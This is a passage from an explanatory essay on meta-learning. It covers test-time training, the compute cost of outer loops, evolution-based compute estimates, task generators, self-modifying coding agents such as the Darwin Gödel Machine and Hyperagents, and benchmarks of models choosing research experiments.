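The old knowledge thus moves into the extra weights instead of overwriting something else. The model generates its own practice text for the imitation, which serves the same purpose as reviewing the first lesson in the two-weight example. The extra weights can exist from the beginning and stay switched off until the model needs them, but a reserve like this will eventually run out.

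After consolidation, the model "dreams" by writing practice texts about recent material. It trains a copy of itself on each selected text and gets a reward if the copy then does better on a task. The model learns to write material that improves its own learning, which is closer to a true outer loop than anything in HOPE's chain. But someone still has to supply the tasks and the measure of success.

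Consolidation without dreaming was more accurate than the original HOPE on the three text-classification tests, again with Llama models of up to 8 billion parameters. Adding consolidation stages also improved performance on long documents.

### Weights trained to change during use

Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, present a simpler rival to HOPE. They start with a nearly standard transformer whose attention covers only the last 8,000 tokens. As the model reads, it keeps training some of its weights to predict the next token. Writing $\ell_t$ for the loss on token $t$, it makes one update after each batch of $b$ tokens (about 1,000):

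$$W_i = W_{i-1} - \eta\,\frac{1}{b}\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{batch } i} \nabla \ell_t(W_{i-1}).$$

The outer loop chooses the starting weights $W_0$ to minimise the average loss over whole texts, with each batch scored before the model trains on it. MAML uses the same principle, but with a task's dataset in place of a single text. To protect knowledge from pretraining, only the last quarter of the network's blocks change, and each of these also has a second feedforward layer that stays fixed.

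In a small experiment that isolated the value of the outer loop, Tandon and colleagues removed attention completely, so the model could remember earlier tokens only by changing its weights. These updates barely helped when the model began with ordinary weights, but when its starting weights had been trained for this purpose, it did almost as well as a model with full attention. This is unusually clear evidence that meta-learning can make lasting changes to weights more useful, though the texts had only 128 tokens.

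With 3 billion parameters, the full method predicted text slightly better than a full-attention transformer at every length up to 128,000 tokens, and it processed the longest texts 2.7 times as fast. Part of its advantage appeared before the first update. Tandon and colleagues suggest this is because its starting weights only have to suit the next stretch of text, not everything that might follow, as fixed weights do.

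The method was much worse at recalling details. In one test, the model had to find a passkey hidden in a long text. The second column gives the chance that a passkey placed uniformly at random lies within the last 8,000 tokens, where the model can still find it using attention.

| Length of text | Chance that attention still covers the passkey | Test-time training | Full attention |
|---|---|---|---|
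| 8,000 tokens | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 16,000 | 50% | 46% | 100% |
| 32,000 | 25% | 24% | 100% |
| 64,000 | 12.5% | 13% | 100% |
| 128,000 | 6% | 6% | 99% |

The two middle columns are nearly identical, so the changing weights appear to have stored almost none of the passkeys. Tandon and colleagues expected weak recall because compression leaves out details that seem irrelevant to the rest of the text, such as an arbitrary code. The weights instead stored what helped to predict the book, perhaps including its style and subject.

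Tandon and colleagues place Titans and *Nested Learning* in a family of designs in which each layer learns to link keys to values. When they replaced that goal with next-token prediction in a model of 760 million parameters, the loss fell slightly, from 2.819 to 2.806. However, they tested another member of the family, not HOPE.

Behrouz and colleagues object that what a model learns through test-time training is lost when the context ends, because the model starts the next text from its original weights. An engineer could save the changed weights. But the outer loop prepared the starting weights for texts of at most 128,000 tokens, so nothing ensures that the model would still learn well after reading a thousand such texts in a row.

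### Notes and long contexts

Today's agents mostly manage without changing their weights. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra learned the games almost perfectly when it kept its earlier reasoning, and Frieder's much smaller agent did well with notes saved in files.

External storage can also imitate a set of memories that update at different speeds. *Hallucination Mitigation with Agentic AI, Nested Learning, and AI Sustainability* (2026) describes agents with two stores of past prompts and responses, one for recent exchanges and one for those that proved frequent or important. The context window is the fastest memory. In a test with 310 prompts, the agents found a usable stored answer 47.7% of the time. Reusing answers saves work, but this rate measures how often requests repeat, not whether the agents improved.

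In the BABILong tests, a Llama model that looked up passages in an external store lost accuracy as the input grew, but its accuracy stayed roughly steady beyond 256,000 tokens. The translation test didn't include a model with an external store. An agent could have saved its Kalamang material in a file, studied Manchu, and then reopened the file to translate from Kalamang.

Files are the better place for a passkey, because they preserve it exactly and people can read, correct or delete what they contain. They are less suited to skills that consist of many small adjustments. A person who has learned Kalamang can read a new sentence without opening the grammar book, while an agent that keeps the book in a file has to work through the relevant pages again in every new context.

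## What the outer loop costs and who supplies the tasks

An agent that keeps a grammar book in a file uses computation to reread it in every new context. Meta-learning instead uses a great deal of computation in advance so that later learning needs little. The amount depends mostly on the number of loops, because an outer loop can test its settings only by running the loop inside it.

### How each level multiplies the cost

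Suppose an inner loop takes 1,000 steps to learn a task. The outer loop makes 1,000 changes to its settings and tries the current settings on 100 tasks before each change. Training then takes 1,000 × 100 × 1,000 inner steps, or 100 million. Suppose a third level also needs 1,000 changes and repeats the whole two-level training for each of them. The total is then 100 billion steps. In the table, a step is assumed to take a thousandth of a second.

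| Levels | Inner steps | Time on one processor | Time with the 100 tasks running side by side |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1,000 | 1 second | – |
| Two | 100 million | 28 hours | 17 minutes |
| Three | 100 billion | 3.2 years | 12 days |

Extra processors help with the 100 tasks, but they can't shorten the chain of changes, since each change depends on the result of the last.

Outer-loop training saves steps overall only if people use the finished learner often enough. If two-level training saves 900 of the 1,000 steps on every new task, it makes up for the steps spent on training after about 111,000 tasks. If a third level then saves half of the remaining 100 steps, it needs two billion tasks to do the same. A third level is therefore hard to justify as a way of saving steps, but easier to justify if it makes some tasks learnable at all, as it did for Miconi's small networks.

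An outer loop multiplies the computation only if it has to wait for the result of a complete inner run. The outer loop of Sutton's IDBD, for example, works during a single run and adds only a little arithmetic to each step.

### What the shortcuts distort

Most outer loops save some of this computation by using less than a complete inner run, most simply by stopping each run early. Suppose a learner has to find a number that is 10 away from its starting point. At each step it measures the remaining distance, with a random error whose standard deviation is 5, and moves a fixed fraction of the measured distance. The table gives its expected squared error.

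| Step size | After 1 step | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 20 | 17 |
| 0.05 | 90 | 0.6 |

An outer loop that evaluates only the first step will choose a step size of 0.8, the best value for that step. After 1,000 steps, that step size leaves about 26 times as much error as the small one, because large steps keep fitting the noise.

Approximating the outer gradient also saves computation, as Finn and colleagues did when they dropped MAML's second derivatives. In the two-task example from the first section, the exact gradient gives each task the weight $c(1-\alpha c)^2$, which puts the starting point at 2.5. The approximation leaves out one factor of $(1-\alpha c)$, so both tasks have a weight of 0.75 and the starting point moves to 5, halfway towards joint training's 7.5. The mean loss after adaptation is 4.7, compared with 3.5 for the exact method and 8.2 for joint training. The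 approximation keeps three quarters of the benefit in this example, but it may keep less on other tasks.

RL² adapts to new tasks without retraining by learning in the network's memory. Someone still has to generate all the experience it trains on. This kind of learner can also fail on sequences longer than those it was trained on, as some of Grau-Moya and colleagues' transformers did.

An outer loop driven by real outcomes can correct such distortions, but it learns very slowly. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a business that makes millions of decisions and whose only feedback is whether it goes bankrupt, which is one bit of information for all those decisions. The essay describes many systems, including firms and animals, as a fast inner loop that may be wrong and a slow outer loop that eventually removes the failures.

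### The price of evolution's search

Natural selection is the largest outer loop known to have produced general intelligence. Ajeya Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how much computation it used by multiplying its duration by the computation performed per second. Animals with neurons appeared roughly 600 million years ago, or about $10^{16}$ seconds. Cotra assumed that the average ancestor resembled a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system performs perhaps 10,000 FLOP (basic arithmetic operations) a second, and that about $10^{21}$ such animals were alive at any time. Together they perform $10^{25}$ FLOP a second, for a total of about $10^{41}$ FLOP.

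| Process | Computation, in FLOP |
|---|---|
| Training AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program | $10^{23}$ |
| One human brain, from birth to age 32 | $10^{24}$ |
| Training Grok 4 | $5 \times 10^{26}$ |
| All nervous systems in human evolutionary history | $10^{41}$ |

Grok 4 had the largest known training run, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development. Evolution used about 200 trillion times as much computation. Companies have probably trained larger models in 2026, but even a run five times the size of Grok 4's would leave evolution ahead by a factor of 40 trillion. Epoch AI estimates that training computation grows about fivefold a year. At that rate, matching evolution would take another 20 years.

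The estimate could be far too low. *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* (2022) objects that the anchor counts only neurons, although evolution also needed a complex world for animals to live in. Simulating that world could add many orders of magnitude to the estimate, or less if a search can succeed in worlds far simpler than the Earth. Cotra acknowledges other omissions, such as the evolution that preceded neurons.

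Epoch AI notes that figures like the one for Grok 4 cover only the final training run, not the experiments that led to it. Those experiments are also an outer loop, in which people choose the next trial. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computation for research and development in 2024 and was projected to spend about $9 billion in 2025.

A thousand complete training runs would be a small outer loop by the standards of the first table. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) estimated that it could do this many each month, and expected a Microsoft site to exceed 225 a month by the end of 2027. A thousand runs would take about four years at 20 a month and about four and a half months at 225. An automated search over complete models of GPT-4's size is therefore becoming feasible, but GPT-4 dates from 2023, and today's largest models cost much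 more to train.

### Skipping the search means supplying its results

Few people propose to repeat evolution's search. Clune wants to imitate only its essentials, and Byrnes expects engineers to write the learning algorithm themselves. Cotra also expects engineers to need much less computation than evolution did. The size of an animal population depends on how many animals its surroundings can feed, which may be far more than an efficient search needs. Whether an animal leaves descendants also depends heavily on luck, while engineers can test directly for the behaviour they want.

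AlphaStar offers a rough check on whether engineers are more efficient than evolution. Its training used less computation than evolution performed in one second, so if engineers were only as efficient as evolution, it should have been about as capable as the earliest animals with neurons, which were probably tiny and jellyfish-like. Instead, it played a complicated strategy game very well. Cotra gave a 10% probability to needing about as much computation as evolution used, 80% to needing less, and 10% to needing more.

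But engineers who skip the search have to supply its results themselves. A human brain learns for a lifetime using about a five-hundredth of the computation that went into Grok 4, so if engineers could start with what a human infant is born with, computation would no longer be the obstacle. Infants may be born with a sense of what faces look like, how languages work and how objects move. Cotra pointed out that researchers might need considerable trial and error to build in such priors. The genome specifies them, along with the rest of the body, in about 750 megabytes, but she doubted that anyone could quickly design something similar. A network with so few parameters and as much computation as a brain would perform millions of operations per parameter at every step, whereas ordinary networks perform between one and a hundred.

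Language models are trained on another source, text written by people with evolved brains. This text already contains much of the knowledge about objects, motives and causes that evolution and several thousand years of culture produced. That may be why models could learn unfamiliar games by 2026 with a minute fraction of the computation evolution used. It also makes their success weak evidence of how much computation a search would need to find the same things from scratch. Text is a poorer source for skills that people rarely put into words, such as how hard to grip an egg.

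### Where the tasks come from

An outer loop also needs tasks, and many researchers still make them by hand, as with Meta-World's 50 families of robot tasks. According to *A Model-Driven Approach for Developing Families of Reinforcement Learning Environments* (2026), it is still largely manual work to build environments that are valid, similar enough to belong together and different enough to be useful, and then to order them sensibly.

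*Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) distinguishes between collecting more attempts, adding tasks within one world and adding worlds with different rules. An agent can learn to cope with changing rules only by training in worlds with different rules, and those rules take the most work to write by hand.

Varying tasks at random is easy, but it wastes runs on tasks that are too hard or too easy to learn from. ORBIT's training method, for example, runs each task four times and learns by comparing the results. If each run is scored only as a success or a failure, the method learns nothing from a task when all four runs end the same way. This happens in 96% of cases when the agent's success rate on the task is 1%, but in only 12.5% when it is 50%.

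Some generators therefore aim for a particular success rate. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes one called GenEnv, which is rewarded for producing tasks whose success rate stays close to a target. However, a task can meet a 50% target even when practice doesn't help, such as guessing coin flips. Another method in the survey, PAIRED, trains two agents and rewards the generator when one does much better than the other. Trivial tasks, impossible tasks and pure luck produce no lasting gap, so a lasting gap means that at least one agent has found something the other could still learn. The Adaptive Agent's curriculum used a related measure of regret.

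Neither rule requires tasks to be new. A generator can keep an agent at a 50% success rate indefinitely with mazes that differ only in where the walls are. OMNI and OMNI-EPIC, two systems mentioned in *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), use language models to choose tasks that people would find interesting. The search still depends on human judgment, but that judgment comes from the language model's training text instead of from people designing each task.

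### Whether generated worlds resemble real ones

*Agent-World* (2026) takes some of its structure from the real world. It starts with thousands of real themes, searches the web for databases on each, and builds tools that let an agent read and change them. It then generates tasks whose results a program can check, and makes those tasks harder. Agents train across many of these environments at once. The system also tests the agents for weaknesses and generates more environments and tasks to address them. This comes closer to Clune's third pillar than XLand did, because people no longer write the rules of each world.

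Training on random games helped GREMLIN's update rule perform better on human-made games, and training on random programs slightly helped Grau-Moya and colleagues' networks on algorithmic tasks. Randomly generated games and programs therefore contain some useful structure, but neither result comes close to showing that they contain enough to produce general intelligence.

Checkable tasks may leave out much of what makes real work difficult. In a generated shop, an agent might have to find an order, confirm that it is less than 30 days old and issue a refund. In a real shop, the customer may have the date wrong or want an apology more than the money, or two records may conflict. A program can't easily check whether an agent handled such cases well, so a generator that keeps only checkable tasks will tend to discard them.

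A generator's habits can also make its worlds less varied than their number suggests. Suppose that all generated families share a deviation from real ones, with a variance of $s$. In the earlier calculation with $F$ families and $N$ tasks, the expected squared error of the top-level estimate then becomes

$$s + \frac{1}{F} + \frac{1}{N}.$$

More families and tasks reduce the last two terms but leave $s$ unchanged. If $s$ is 0.2, a million generated families are worth no more than five real ones. Sutton and Javed's objection to synthetic data amounts to saying that $s$ is large. Agent-World's use of real databases should reduce $s$, but measuring it would require a test on environments that weren't generated the same way.

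### Agents that rewrite their own code

AI systems can also take over the search itself. An early example is the Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which is based on Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. It tests whether a change is beneficial, whereas the original required a proof. Clune is one of the paper's senior authors.

The system consists of coding agents, each of which combines a language model with Python code that determines how to use it. The model's weights stay fixed, but the agent can change the code. The search begins with one simple agent and repeats these steps:

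1. Choose a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. Have the parent read the records of its own test results and propose an improvement.
3. Have it make that change to its own code, producing a new agent.
4. Test the new agent on programming tasks and, if it can still edit code, add it to the archive.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks used from SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, compared with 20% for the first agent. It had gained better tools for editing files and now made several attempts at a task and picked the best. These changes also helped when the agent ran on other language models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the model used in the search, they raised the score from 19% to 59.5%.

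On Polyglot, a benchmark with several programming languages, the score rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks that guided the search, but from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full set. The gain was nearly a third smaller on the full set, as one would expect after picking the best of many noisy scores.

When the first agent made all the changes, progress soon slowed. Progress was also worse when the system kept only the latest agent, because one bad change made later improvements harder. In the main run, two ancestors of the best agent scored lower than their parents, so a search that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

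A single run on SWE-bench took about two weeks, even though the system first tested every new agent on 10 tasks and gave larger tests only to promising ones. This saves computation but may reject an agent that would have done better on a larger test. People also wrote the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive, and the agents could not change them. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that guides its search by how productive all of an agent's descendants are. This makes sense because an agent's own score may not predict what its offspring can do.

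### Improving the improver

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that an agent that gets better at the test also gets better at changing itself. That is plausible when both tasks involve programming, but an agent that gets better at writing poetry doesn't necessarily get better at editing its own code. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, addressed this by combining a task agent and a meta agent in one program. The task agent does the work, and the meta agent edits both the task agent and itself, so it needs no further agent above it.

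The most informative experiment tested whether a meta agent had learned anything general. Zhang and colleagues first ran the system on predicting which research papers a conference would accept and on designing reward functions for a simulated robot. They then prevented the resulting meta agents from changing further and gave them the unfamiliar task of improving a program that grades solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. The table shows the median improvement in accuracy after 50 rounds, on a scale where 1 is perfect grading.

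| What carried over from the earlier tasks | Improvement in grading |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| The task agent only | 0.10 |
| The meta agent only | 0.62 |
| Both | 0.63 |

Almost all the benefit came from the part that makes improvements. In earlier runs, it had added code to track scores across generations and a memory for ideas about what had worked. Both are useful in almost any field.

The size of the effect is somewhat misleading because the first grading program scored zero for not producing answers in the required format, and part of the improvement came from fixing that. In a longer experiment of 200 rounds, in which the meta agent could keep changing, a system that started from scratch reached 0.61 and one with a transferred start reached 0.64, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The earlier tasks mainly made improvement faster, which is still the purpose of learning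 to learn.

The language models, the tasks and the method of evaluation stayed fixed in these experiments. Zhang and colleagues say they have not shown unlimited or accelerating self-improvement.

### Choosing experiments well

Both systems depend on the quality of the changes that a language model proposes. With better proposals, the search needs fewer trials, so the outer loop uses less compute. Better proposals also weaken Byrnes's argument that a search learns too little from each round, because an agent that reads the records of a failed trial can learn much more than it could from a score alone.

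In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how efficiently models choose experiments on eight unpublished problems in AI research, such as selecting training data. A fixed coding agent ran the experiments that each model designed and interpreted, so programming skill mattered little. Each attempt could use a single H100 processor for up to 40 hours. The researchers recruited 24 human experts, at least two per problem, and used the best expert attempt at each problem as the baseline. If the expert needed 20 hours to reach a score and the model needed 10, the model would count as twice as efficient.

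Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the expert baseline, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost $282 on average, while the experts' cost $9,123, including their pay. The efficiency of the leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025. Before that, it had doubled every 14 months. But the quality of their final results, regardless of the computation used, had doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

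A 2.3-fold gain in efficiency would cut the 100 million steps in the two-level example to about 43 million. But adding a third level would multiply the steps by 1,000, and efficiency would have to double about ten times to offset that.

The problems also suited automation, since each had a clear score that the coding agent could compute quickly. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four problems, the efficiency of the earlier Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times the baseline. The drop wasn't statistically significant with so few problems. The experts had worked with the score available. In the transcripts Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the best experts measured how much results varied by chance and ignored improvements smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

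None of the 540 classified model submissions contained a newly invented method. Most either tuned a known recipe or combined existing parts. The human submissions contained no inventions either (72% combined existing parts, 20% tuned a known recipe and 8% modified an existing part), so this result doesn't distinguish models from experts on problems of this size. It leaves open whether models could find the sort of new learning algorithm Clune has in mind.

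Choosing a problem is a different skill, and TasteVal doesn't test it. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had models choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers and 50% for guessing. These figures measure agreement with the researchers' preferences, and the researchers may be wrong about which project would have succeeded.

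### Meta-learning or automated research

Schmidhuber treats recursive self-improvement and meta-learning as one subject, and by his standard a system that rewrites its own code in a general programming language is at least a candidate for both. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* also traces *Hyperagents* back to his Gödel machine. The transferred meta agents also did meta-learning in the ordinary sense, on a small scale. The models in TasteVal were doing automated research rather than meta-learning, because each attempt started afresh, so nothing a model learned on one problem helped it with the next.

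The label affects whose view the results support. If machines find ways of learning that people didn't design and that work in unfamiliar fields, Clune's prediction gains support. If they mostly read papers, combine known methods and test the combinations, they are following his manual path, only faster and more cheaply. General intelligence produced that way would better fit Drexler's picture of automated AI research. Byrnes could also accept much of it, since people can read a change to a Python program but not a learning rule spread over millions of weights.

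Automated research is hard to distinguish from a search for better learners that starts from nothing, because successful research can also produce better learners. Human researchers have run an outer loop like this for decades, and the transformer is one of its products. The systems described here still rely heavily on what those researchers wrote, so they are closer to automated research.
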